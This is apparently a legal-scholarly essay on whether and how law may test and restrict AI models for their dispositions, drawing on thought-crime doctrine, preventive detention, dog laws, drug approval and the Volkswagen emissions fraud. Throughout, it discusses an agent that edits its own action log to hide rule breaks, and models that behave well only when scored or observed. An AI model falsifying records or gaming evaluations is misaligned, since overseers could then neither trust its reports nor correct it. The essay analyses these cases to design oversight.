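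This reason may hold for people, but it hardly applies to a finished model. Unless someone changes the log-editing agent or its surroundings, it will keep editing the log about as often. The company can change its mind, though, and a fair rule would give it time to do so between learning of a bad result and facing a penalty. Users should have the same chance, since someone who asks a chatbot about poisons and then drops the subject has done no more than many novelists do.

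The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen argued, as a third reason, that if the law punished every wicked thought, "all mankind would be criminals". Mendlow answers that the same would be true if the law punished every unkind act. Legislatures already pick out the serious acts, so they could do the same for thoughts.

Stephen's worry does apply to developers if the rule treats every bad test result as a violation. Testers who try hard enough can probably get any capable model to misbehave somewhere, so every developer would be a violator and officials could choose whom to pursue. A legislature can avoid this by naming a few serious behaviours and by penalising companies for hiding or ignoring results instead of for obtaining them.

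### Mendlow's argument from freedom of mind

Mendlow thinks these practical reasons fail to explain why punishing a thought wrongs the thinker himself, even when the thought is dangerous and easy to prove. A firm intention to kill can create as much risk as reckless driving, which the law readily punishes. His own explanation has four steps:

1. When someone is committing a crime, the state may in principle use reasonable force to stop him simply because it is a crime. Police may lead a bomb-maker out of his laboratory, for instance.
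2. If stopping someone by force on that ground would violate his rights, then so would punishing him for the same thing. The state may therefore punish only what it could in principle forcibly prevent. Mendlow calls this the Enforceability Constraint.
3. People have a right of mental integrity, which forbids the state to reach into their minds and change a thought by force merely because the thought is wrong.
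4. It follows that the state may not punish people for their thoughts.

The second step includes the words "in principle" because the state may sometimes punish conduct that it may not forcibly stop. Mendlow imagines a drug-maker who works in a treehouse, where police could stop him only by cutting down the tree and paralysing him. They may not do that, but only because it would injure him so badly. He has no right to make the drugs, so the state may still punish him. To test the third step, Mendlow imagines a device that could find and remove evil intentions without any other damage. He thinks the state would still be wrong to use it.

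The right of mental integrity is not absolute. The Supreme Court has allowed a prison to force antipsychotic drugs on a seriously ill inmate if he is dangerous and the treatment is in his medical interest. Mendlow would let police interrupt a terrorist's intention with a stun grenade, because they would be preventing an explosion, not correcting a thought. He would also allow the state to question people about their intentions, watch them and follow them.

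According to CrimProf Blog's *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019), Brennan-Marquez replies that if the state may punish only what it may control, it may also directly control whatever it may punish, which would greatly expand its power. Mendlow presents the Constraint as something the legal system presupposes, and says he has not fully justified it. Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, reaches a similar conclusion without the Constraint. He argues that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, which includes forming beliefs and intentions that may turn out to be odious.

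Neither argument protects a developer from a testing rule. A company's decision to release a model is not a private thought, and a court could order the company not to release it, so the Enforceability Constraint allows the state to punish the release too. Mendlow also says the Constraint does not apply outside criminal law, where courts can often award damages for conduct they could not have stopped.

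Users do have minds for the state to respect. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which Mendlow discusses, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on possessing obscene material at home and said the government could not control people's private thoughts. A law that tested models for their political opinions and penalised the wrong ones would affect what millions of people read, and those readers could fairly raise a similar objection. They would have no such objection to a test of whether a model falsifies records.

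The argument protects the model only if the model has a mind with rights, because the third step applies only to such a mind.

### The developer is the one who acts

A testing law applies to the company, and the analogy with thought crime fails mainly because it treats the model as the accused. The company chose the training data, rewarded some outputs and penalised others, and will decide whether to sell the result. If it doesn't run the tests the law requires, it has failed to perform a legal duty, and courts can punish that just as they can punish a failure to file a tax return.

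Inspection also differs from punishment. Mendlow describes criminal punishment as the most severe form of sanction and censure. An official who asks for test results does not condemn anyone, and a licensing requirement or an order to fix a fault before release need not imply that anyone did wrong.

The best reply is that an inspection can end in a penalty. Suppose a statute forbids the release of any agent that edits its log in more than 1% of test runs. A company's agent does so in 1.5%, and the company releases it anyway. No customer is harmed, but a regulator fines the company $20 million. The company may feel that it has been fined for a crime that its software might have committed.

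This fine is defensible because it punishes the company for releasing a product after a warning. The criminal law punishes reckless drivers who hit nobody and people who store explosives that never go off. The company could still object that the 1% limit was arbitrary or the test poor, and it should have a way to contest both. But these objections concern the quality of the rule, and they would apply equally to a badly chosen speed limit.

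A different statute might fine any company whose model fails the test, whether or not the company releases it. The company would then owe money because of what its model is like, which is uncomfortably close to what California did in *Robinson*. It might have trained the model with great care and found the fault only because it looked for one. A model could also fail by chance. An agent that edited its log in only 0.5% of runs over the long term, half the permitted rate, would still have about an 8% chance of doing so three or more times in 200 runs and failing the test.

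The Model Penal Code's treatment of possession suggests a reasonable limit. A developer should face punishment for keeping a dangerous model only if it knew of the danger and had time to do something about it. In a similar example from Husak, two men buy marijuana. Dave knows what he is buying, while Eric reasonably thinks he is buying oregano. Both acted, but only Dave deserves blame. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored its test results deserves more blame than one whose careful tests found nothing.

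A legislature might try to avoid these limits by calling a heavy fine a civil penalty, since civil cases lack most of the protections of a criminal trial. American courts usually accept that label, though they occasionally treat a penalty as criminal if its purpose or effect is punitive enough. Publishing a failed test can also harm a company more than a fine would. A developer therefore needs a chance to challenge a finding even when the consequence is not called a punishment.

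### If models had moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. If AI models had moral status, the third step of Mendlow's argument would then apply to them, because retraining alters a model's internal workings directly and without its consent. A law requiring a developer to remove a model's tendency to deceive would resemble Mendlow's imaginary device for removing evil intentions.

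Abbott and Sarch (2019) state in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that AIs are not conscious and have no interests or well-being. Their article predates today's models, and no accepted test could settle the matter. But Mendlow suspects that the right of mental integrity rests on more than consciousness, namely a person's interest in controlling who they are. A model might be able to suffer without having that interest.

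Even if models had such a right, it would be a weak reason to wait until they act in deployment. Developers already retrain models constantly for commercial reasons, so the objection would apply to the whole industry, with or without a testing law. Waiting would not protect the model either, since a developer would probably retrain or delete a model that had caused a disaster.

Training also differs from forced medication because it creates whatever mind there may be, so during pre-training there is no earlier character to override. Mendlow thinks compulsory schooling may be compatible with mental integrity because it engages a child's reason instead of bypassing it, but training by reward does not obviously engage reason in this way. Training most resembles forced medication when a developer retrains a finished model with settled tendencies.

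Testing is easier to defend than retraining. If the state may question and watch a human suspect, it may presumably watch a model at work, although a test that deceived or distressed a being with feelings would need some justification. Under the Supreme Court's rules on forced medication, the state generally has to consider less intrusive methods first. The same approach could be used with models under uncertainty. For the log-editing agent, this would mean removing its permission to write to the log before trying to change its character.

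### Putting the model itself on trial

The act requirement would apply to models directly if courts could convict them. Abbott and Sarch examine the idea of convicting AI through the case of Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an exhibition, and the Swiss police seized it in 2015. They later returned the program, but not the Ecstasy, to its makers.

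Here the police could easily identify the people responsible. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no human has acted with criminal fault. Punishing the machine would probably not deter other machines, but destroying a valuable system might make developers and owners more careful. A conviction might also give victims some satisfaction by officially condemning what happened to them.

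One objection to punishing an AI is that it has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that a corporation has none of its own either, and that courts attribute its employees' intentions to it. Courts could likewise attribute a developer's intentions to an AI, although this helps little when no developer had a guilty intention. Legislatures could instead create offences that require no guilty mind, or courts could develop a way to identify the equivalent of intention in the AI itself. Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI but that the drawbacks are too great. Convicting an AI would require radical changes in the law and might encourage the belief that AIs have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans and wider civil liability.

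If a legislature made AI agents criminally liable, it would need to decide what counts as an act. The Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement, and most agents have no body. A court could treat a command that changes a file as equivalent to a bodily movement. It could then convict an agent for deleting a customer's records, but not for merely being disposed to delete them.

It is unclear whom this restriction would protect. If Abbott and Sarch are right that AIs have no interests, a model loses nothing when a court convicts it unfairly, but its owners and users do. If models do have interests, they have a claim to the act requirement's protection and probably to many other protections. In either case, the restriction would still allow a regulator to order the developer to repair the model, since that order would not convict anyone.

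### What the log-editing agent has done

The agent's three edits were acts, even though they took place in a simulation. A human employee who made them might even be guilty of an attempted crime. Under section 5.01, a court judges an attempt by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be, so a man who fires at a dummy believing it is his enemy can be guilty of attempted murder. Likewise, if falsifying his firm's real records would have been a crime, an employee who believed he was doing so could not defend himself by showing that the records were fake. He would have a good defence if he knew he was in an exercise.

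But no court can convict the agent, and the company did not edit the log. In a case against the company, the three edits would therefore only be evidence, both of the agent's disposition and of what the company knew from that day on. If the agent believed the log was real, the edits are better evidence of what it would do at work.

The company has trained an agent, tested it and found a fault, and none of this deserves punishment. A legislature could make it an offence to conceal the three runs or to release the agent without dealing with the fault, and either act would satisfy the act requirement. So far the company only intends to release the agent next month. The act requirement prevents a court from convicting its managers for that intention, but it does not prevent a regulator from ordering them to wait.

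## How the law already judges dispositions in people, animals and products

The act requirement restricts punishment, but governments also try to prevent harm without punishing anyone. Judges keep some defendants in jail before trial because of what they might do if released. Regulators bar companies from selling a drug or a car until tests show how it is likely to perform. Many of these systems have operated for decades, so there is evidence about which safeguards they need and how often their predictions are wrong.

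### Locking people up to prevent harm

In 1986 a federal judge kept Anthony Salerno in jail before his trial on racketeering charges. Prosecutors called him the boss of the Genovese crime family and had witnesses ready to link him to two murder plots. The law still presumed him innocent, but the judge concluded that he would be dangerous if released. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold the Bail Reform Act of 1984, the statute that allowed this detention.

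Salerno argued that jail before conviction is punishment. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this depends first on whether the legislature meant to punish. If it didn't, a court asks whether the restriction serves some other purpose and whether it is excessive for that purpose. Congress wanted to prevent crimes by people on bail, and it carefully limited the power to jail defendants before trial. Prosecutors can seek detention only in serious cases. The defendant gets a prompt hearing, where he can have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. The government must show by clear and convincing evidence that no condition of release would keep the public safe. That standard falls between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". The judge must give written reasons, the defendant can appeal quickly, and other laws limit how long he can wait for trial.

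Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the majority had let Congress avoid the Constitution by relabelling punishment as regulation. By the same reasoning, he wrote, Congress could find that unemployed people commit much violent crime and impose a night-time curfew on all of them. He also noted that the government apparently stopped regarding Salerno's co-defendant, Vincent Cafaro, as a threat once Cafaro agreed to work for it as a covert agent.

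Ten years later, in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Kansas to keep confining a man who was due to leave prison. Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children repeatedly since the 1950s, and he testified that only his death would guarantee that he never did so again. A 1994 Kansas law allowed the state to keep such people in custody. Five justices held that this was not punishment. Kansas used his past crimes only as evidence of what he might do next, and it didn't have to prove a guilty mind. The threat of confinement was also unlikely to deter people who could not control themselves. The state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, prove it again every year, and release him once he was safe.

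The law also required "more than a mere predisposition to violence". Kansas had to prove past sexual violence, or at least a charge of it, and a present mental condition that made more violence likely. The U.S. Supreme Court added that dangerousness alone does not ordinarily justify confining someone indefinitely. But it accepted that a state may hold a person whom nobody can treat, just as it may quarantine someone with an incurable contagious disease. An inmate whose confinement a court renews every year until he dies may see little difference between that and a life sentence.

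These cases are useful for AI rules because they link the restriction to the danger. If a regulator orders the company to hold back the log-editing agent until it has repaired the fault, the restriction ends when the danger does. A fine for the three edits looks more like punishment, because the company would still owe it after the repair. The company also has much less at stake than Salerno or Hendricks had. It would lose money rather than freedom if the release were delayed, so a regulator could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

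### How often predictions about people are right

Courts and hospitals often use structured questionnaires and scoring systems to judge whether someone is likely to be violent. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results from 73 samples, covering 24,847 people in 13 countries whom researchers had followed for about four years on average.

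Tools for predicting violence sort people into low, moderate and high risk. Fazel and colleagues counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. In the median sample, 41% of those flagged went on to be violent (the positive predictive value), and 91% of those rated low risk did not (the negative predictive value).

In a group of 1,000 people, 320 would be violent if the rate matched the median sample. The tools flagged 92% of violent people, so they would flag 294 of the 320. But they cleared only 36% of the others, so they would also flag 435 of the 680 people who will never be violent. Only about 40% of the flags would be correct, so a flag raises a person's estimated chance of violence from 32% to just 40%, whereas a low-risk result reduces it to under 10%. The tools are therefore much better at identifying people who can safely go home than people who need to be locked up.

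A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous people. Sexual offences are harder to predict with these tools, partly because they are rarer. According to the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, only 23% of the people flagged by tools that predict sexual offending went on to commit a sexual offence. Some of the others may have committed unrecorded offences. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools should not be the sole basis for detaining, sentencing or releasing anyone.

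A later review that Fazel co-wrote found little improvement. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covered 50 studies of 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. The reviewers measured accuracy as the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later offends than to one who doesn't, so a coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For violent reoffending, the four tools with enough good data scored between 0.64 and 0.72. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, and only one study had checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk went on to offend.

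### Dangerous dogs

Under an old common-law rule, an owner who knows that his dog is dangerous may keep it, but he must pay for the injury if it bites someone, however careful he was. An earlier bite is the usual proof that he knew, but a habit of lunging at visitors can be enough. The rule's weakness is that it favours owners who ignore how their dogs behave, and many American states now make owners liable for a first bite too.

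Other laws restrict dogs by type. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 bans several types, including the pit bull terrier and, more recently, the XL Bully. Officials identify them by physical features, and in a dispute the owner must prove that his dog is not one of them. A court can still let him keep a dog that poses no danger to the public, on conditions such as neutering it and muzzling it in public.

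A law that covers every AI model above a set amount of training computation has the same advantages and defects as a breed ban. Officials can apply it easily, but they learn nothing from it about how a particular model behaves. It is better suited to choosing which models to test than which to forbid.

Animal shelters come closest to dispositional evaluation. Before offering a dog for adoption, many shelters provoke it to see whether it will growl or bite. Staff may push a fake hand into its food bowl or show it a doll that stands in for a child. Some shelters fail a dog for a single growl, and a dog that fails may be put down.

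Patronek and Bradley (2016), in *No better than flipping a coin*, argue that no realistic version of such a test can work well. Shelters usually remove obviously dangerous dogs on arrival, so few of the dogs tested are dangerous, and even a good test will then fail many harmless ones. They calculate that for any plausible accuracy, a failed test is at best little better than a coin flip at identifying a dog that will cause problems at home, and is often much worse.

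The National Canine Research Council's *When you do the math, behavior evaluations flunk* discloses that both authors are affiliated with the council, but their conclusion is easy to reproduce. They cite a survey in which 15.6% of pet dogs had bitten someone familiar, sometimes only in play. Suppose that the same share of shelter dogs will bite, and that a test correctly identifies 85% of biters and 85% of non-biters. Of 1,000 dogs, it will correctly fail 133 and wrongly fail 127, so almost half of its failures are false alarms. If only 5% of the dogs will bite, the share of false alarms rises to 77%.

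Patronek and Bradley also doubt that anyone could measure a shelter test's accuracy properly. Researchers would have to let families take home dogs that had failed the test, then see whether they bit anyone. Shelters that do place such dogs tell the adopters how to avoid trouble, which changes the result. The same problem affects preventive detention, because a person in jail cannot show that the prediction about him was wrong.

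*The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment* reports on shelters that stopped testing whether dogs guard their food. More dogs found homes, and the number of injuries did not change. But there were only 104 incidents among 14,180 dogs, so a small increase would have been hard to detect. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2019) reports that Patronek and Bradley, in later research, recommend asking previous owners about a dog's history, verifying any serious incident and watching how the dog behaves in the shelter's daily routine. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to observe a model in ordinary supervised work as well as in staged temptations.

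### Drug approval as a model for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to test new drugs and uses the results to decide whether they may be sold. A company tests a drug on animals, then usually on healthy volunteers and finally on patients. After approval, the FDA can still demand further studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that a company tests more thoroughly when it cannot sell without the regulator's consent, and that one that expects to seek approval for future products has a reason to remain trustworthy. Follow-up after approval is weaker. They cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research.

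Several people have proposed a similar system for frontier AI, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who recommended one to Congress in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell see some conditions in its favour. Training a frontier model is expensive, so there may be few companies to supervise, and the operators of large data centres could detect unreported training. But they also identify serious obstacles:

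- A drug is a fixed molecule, while developers and customers can change a model's behaviour by training it further or giving it new software. The regulator would have to decide when a modified model needs fresh approval.
- An unapproved drug can sit safely on a shelf, but thieves could copy an unapproved model and use it.
- Doctors know to look for liver damage and other common side effects. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and testers tend to check for what they can imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, official stress tests of the housing market did not include a large enough fall in prices.
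- Regulators need staff and access. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing similar.

They stop short of calling the idea impossible, and recommend that governments experiment and learn from other kinds of AI regulation first.

These objections are strongest when a regulator must certify a model as safe in general. The FDA can weigh a drug's side effects against its benefit for patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its risks against. A narrower rule would avoid some of the difficulty, because a regulator doesn't need a complete list of possible harms to ask how often an agent falsifies its log. The regulator would still have to decide when an update makes the earlier result invalid.

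Drug testers have another advantage over AI testers, because a molecule affects the liver the same way inside and outside a trial, while a machine that contains a computer can behave differently when it is tested.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

Before selling a new car model in the EU, a manufacturer must submit a representative vehicle for type approval. If an authority in one member state approves it, the manufacturer can sell the model throughout the EU. American emissions rules also require a certificate before sale, and regulators relied heavily on tests that manufacturers ran themselves. For years, the main emissions test in both places was a laboratory test in which a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds while the car stood on rollers.

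In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work and was not looking for fraud. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road too.

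Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did little to reduce emissions. American regulators then refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat the emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the laboratory test, the car used its emissions controls fully. At other times the software weakened them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

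In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of compensating owners and buying back cars. American courts sent two of its employees to prison.

The European Commission had been developing an on-road test before the scandal because it knew that diesel cars polluted more in traffic than in the laboratory. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass this test, in which a driver takes the car through towns, countryside and motorways with instruments attached. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and has since reduced that allowance. A 2018 law let the Commission check cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

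Volkswagen's cars could meet the emissions limit, and did so whenever their software detected a test, but they were disposed to behave differently in traffic. American and European law had already banned such software, but the ban achieved little until outsiders discovered the difference by measuring cars in traffic. The problem may be harder with AI models, because a model can learn to recognise tests without any engineer intending it to.

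### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | What officials or owners judge | Standard of proof | Consequence | Review | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial detention (US federal) | Danger from a defendant on a serious charge | Clear and convincing evidence | Jail until trial | Quick appeal | Unknown for judges; with risk tools alone, 59% of people flagged for violence were not violent |
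| Civil commitment (Kansas) | Likelihood of sexual violence, given past behaviour and a mental condition | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Confinement until safe | New proof every year | Unknown for courts; with risk tools alone, 77% of people flagged had no known sexual offence afterwards |
| Liability for a dangerous dog | Whether the owner knew of the danger | More likely than not | Damages after an injury | Ordinary appeal | Unknown |
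| Breed ban (Britain) | Physical type | Owner must disprove the type | Destruction, or strict conditions | A court can exempt a safe dog | Unknown |
| Shelter test | Reaction to provocation | Each shelter decides | No adoption, sometimes death | Each shelter decides | By calculation, about half of failures or more are false alarms |
| Drug approval (US) | Benefits and side effects in trials | "Substantial evidence" that the drug works, and adequate evidence of safety | No sale without approval | Further studies, possible withdrawal | No single figure |
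| Vehicle emissions approval (EU) | Emissions in set tests | Measurement against a limit | No sale without approval | Checks on cars in use | No single figure; Volkswagens passed in the laboratory and far exceeded the limit on the road |

Vehicle approval, as the EU has practised it since the Volkswagen case, is the best analogy for a frontier model. Officials require tests before sale, allow for the possibility that the product behaves differently in a laboratory, and keep checking it in use. The analogy fails on measurement. Instruments can measure nitrogen oxides, which are a few well-known gases, but no instrument measures deception. Cars also do roughly the same thing every day, while customers can give an agent almost any task. Approval at the point of sale would also come too late for a model that the developer's engineers are already using.

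A dog owner's liability is a better guide to what should change after a developer gets a bad test result. The company with the log-editing agent resembles an owner whose dog has snapped at three visitors without hurting them. It may keep the agent, but it can no longer claim it had no warning. Unlike a dog, the agent could be working for thousands of customers on the day it is released, so compensation after the first injury may come too late.

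The detention cases offer the best guide to procedure, although a company's interest in selling a product is much weaker than a person's interest in freedom. A regulator that delays a release could give written reasons and let the company challenge the evidence, and it could be required to justify the order again after a fixed period. The regulator would also have an advantage over the court in Kansas, because the company can repair the agent and repeat the test in a sealed simulation to check the repair before release.

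## What the rule should name: intentions, values or behaviour

A law that requires a test before release has to define what the test is for. An emissions law can name a gas and set a limit. A legislator worried about an agent that edits its own log could name what the agent is trying to do, what it cares about, or simply what it does. Here is one clause written in each of these ways:

| Object | Clause | What a regulator would have to prove in court |
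|---|---|---|
| Intention | A developer must not release an agent that intends to hide its actions from the people responsible for it. | The agent made the edits in order to hide something, and not by mistake or while tidying files. |
| Values | A developer must not release an agent that has not internalised the value of honest record-keeping. | The agent lacks this value, even if it usually keeps honest records. |
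| Behaviour | A developer must not release an agent that, when told not to alter the record of its actions, does so in more than 1 in 1,000 runs of the listed scenarios. | The testers ran the listed scenarios and gave the instruction, and the agent's rate of edits is above the limit. |

### Intentions

The first clause comes closest to ordinary moral judgment, because people blame someone more for hiding a mistake than for losing a file. The difficulty is that software may not intend anything.

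The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we can treat a computer as having intentions without first deciding whether it is conscious. Someone playing chess against a computer could in theory predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but in practice she does better by assuming that it wants to win and asking what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It is worth taking whenever it predicts behaviour better than the practical alternatives.

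*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines intention similarly, as consisting largely of a plan or disposition to do what advances some end and avoid what would frustrate it. An agent would meet this definition if it edited the log whenever it had broken a rule, and tried another route when it found the file locked. A court could look for evidence of intention in the agent's instructions, training and written reasoning. The court might also presume that the agent "knows" any information someone has put into it.

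Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has always treated intention as a practical tool. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (Virginia, 1954), a man who had signed away his farm claimed that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because it judged him by how his words and conduct reasonably appeared to the buyer. In an experiment, Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to build a small web server, then sabotaged its work with missing software, locked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. Courts treat such persistence in a person as a sign of purpose. The inference is weaker for this agent because it had only one task and no evident reason to prefer another.

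Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors: how much initiative a system shows, whether it persists, whether its design leads people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting is. Only the first two have much to do with purpose. The others are reasons to hold somebody responsible, which is what they mainly want. They would attribute the system's conduct to the people and companies behind it, and reject making it a legal person.

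Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should apply objective standards, such as whether someone took reasonable care, instead of asking about the AI agent's intentions. In their view, the programs themselves are not the responsible actors. Today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way that humans do, they say, so a law that requires proof of intention might let companies escape liability by using AI. If an agent makes false claims to customers about a product's safety, for example, a prosecutor may find no employee with the guilty knowledge that fraud requires.

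Gervais and Nay call this view "metaphysical denial", but the two proposals differ little in practice. Both would make humans responsible for what agents do, but they disagree about whether a court should describe the agent's conduct as intentional. For a testing law, Ayres and Balkin's approach is simpler, because a court can ask whether a reasonable developer would have released the agent after seeing three edited logs, without hearing experts argue about what the agent meant.

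Another objection is that psychological words lead officials to the wrong remedies. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft explained that long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think that describing the model like a confused person made other remedies harder to see, such as software that detects when a model's outputs drift from their usual pattern. They concede that they cannot show that different words would have changed Microsoft's decisions, and limiting conversation length was sensible whether or not the model is described as confused. They are more persuasive when they argue that psychological words obscure responsibility, since a company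 that says its agent "decided" to delete a customer's files has not named anyone who can answer for the deletion.

Their main legal example is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". They fear that officials will look for the system's purpose instead of asking what outputs it produced and who configured it. The danger is real, but the ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour was the objective or only the effect.

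Investigators still find it useful to talk about intentions. They relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out why so many had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Lasser-Chere and colleagues warn that a model's account of its behaviour comes from the same statistical process as the behaviour, so it is not independent evidence. An engineer can test the explanation and drop it if it fails, but a court that has fined a company based on it cannot reverse its decision as easily.

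### Values

A legislator might want to require agents to care about honest records, because an agent that did would not need a separate rule for every way of falsifying them. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that nobody could check whether an agent met this requirement, and that it would be misguided anyway.

Their first argument concerns what developers can detect when they train a model by scoring its behaviour. Baum and colleagues divide an agent's runs into those with consequences (*ω* = 1), where the result affects training, a test verdict or a decision about release, and those without (*ω* = 0). They then imagine an email agent that must never disclose private messages:

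1. One version of the agent never discloses them. Another discloses none while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the reviews stop.
2. The two versions behave identically whenever *ω* = 1.
3. Training uses only runs in which *ω* = 1, so it gives both versions the same score and cannot favour the honest one.
4. Disguising a test as real work does not help, because the disguised test also has consequences and *ω* is still 1.

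Good behaviour in scored runs cannot prove that an agent would behave well in unscored ones, because the agent may have learned that breaking the norm is penalised only if somebody notices.

The logic is sound, but an agent can react only to what it can detect. If an auditor draws real sessions at random after they have ended, the agent cannot tell during a session whether it will be chosen, so it cannot save its bad behaviour for the sessions that escape. Baum and colleagues reply to a similar idea that whatever marks a session as logged becomes a clue, but a random draw made afterwards leaves no such mark. These audits can show how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary work, though not why it behaves well the rest of the time. They also depend on a record that the agent cannot alter. Baum and colleagues rightly point out that agents can create gaps in observation as well as exploit them,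 and the log-editing agent creates such a gap.

Baum and colleagues' claim that nobody can check a model's sincerity therefore holds, at least while testers rely on behaviour. They accept that studying a model's internal workings could in principle provide better evidence. But researchers who validate such a method against observed behaviour face the same problem. If they instead validate it on models they built to deceive, it may fail on a model whose deception nobody planned.

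The second argument is that rules should not require good character even if it could be proven. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people can benefit from cooperating even when cheating would go unnoticed, but only if others can read their character and exclude cheats. Baum and colleagues answer that nobody can read a model well enough for this, and that a model loses nothing when its developer replaces it. They add that trusting someone's character means letting her weigh reasons, make exceptions and answer for them later, a freedom that people have a claim to but software by default does not. For serious prohibitions, they would make the forbidden act impossible instead of unlikely. Fiduciary law, which governs people who manage other people's affairs, does something similar when it removes a conflict of interest because nobody can verify motives.

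This argument is less convincing. A firm can hire an honest bookkeeper and still lock the ledger, and a legislature could likewise require both good dispositions and locks. Locks also cannot prevent everything, as Baum and colleagues admit in the case of misleading framing. An agent that cannot touch the log still writes the customer a summary of its work, and if it leaves out its failures, it has deceived the customer without using any forbidden command. The company cannot block the agent from writing the summary, because that is part of its job. It can only measure how often the agent leaves out failures and try to reduce it.

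### Obedience to the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would ask agents to obey the law, which mostly avoids the need to choose values for them. Their ideal agent serves its user loyally but refuses to do anything illegal. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law when doing so helps its user and is unlikely to get him into trouble. The henchman resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a person who instead accepts a legal rule as a standard for his own conduct, even if he doubts its morality. O'Keefe and colleagues need an agent only to act like such a person, whether or not it shares his attitude.

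They think the law is a more legitimate standard than a developer's values. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many critics concluded that developers were building their own politics into their products. Elected legislatures make laws, anyone can read them, and courts settle disputes about what they mean. Ethical disputes have no comparable procedure.

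Many crimes require a guilty state of mind, which brings back the problem of intention. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This test is close to Ayres and Balkin's objective standard.

O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about agents that work for governments. In one of their examples, an AI agent runs a prison and tricks the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, and he goes blind. He could sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights statute, but that statute applies only to a "person". If the state is itself immune from such suits, he might get nothing. They would therefore require agents to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before a government could use them in such roles. They are unsure how far to go with private developers,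 but suggest that developers might at least disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

An agent trained to obey the law could behave like Hart's citizen in tests and like Holmes's bad man elsewhere, so Baum and colleagues' doubts apply here too. Existing law also has gaps. For example, editing a log against an employer's instructions may be legal unless a law requires the record or the edit is part of a fraud.

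### Behaviour

The third clause names a behaviour *B*, the conditions *C* in which testers look for it, and a limit on P(*B* | *C*), the chance of *B* under those conditions. It makes no claim about minds. The regulator has to prove that P(*B* | *C*) is above the limit. Lasser-Chere and colleagues list "behavioral dispositions" among the terms they would use instead of words such as "intent" and "values", though they admit the phrase has its own history in psychology.

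Each part of the clause needs careful drafting. If *B* is deleting a line from the log, a developer might train the agent to stop doing that and end up with one that switches off logging instead. Wording such as "makes the record of its actions false or incomplete" covers both, but it needs an exception for routine jobs the operator has authorised, such as removing old files. The conditions matter just as much. An agent with nothing to hide may never touch the log, so some scenarios should let it fail at its task or break another instruction first.

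The limit also has to suit the number of test runs. If the law allows log edits in 1 run in 1,000, 200 runs are too few to show that an agent complies. An agent that edited its log in 1% of runs, ten times the limit, would still have about a 13% chance of making no edits in 200 runs.

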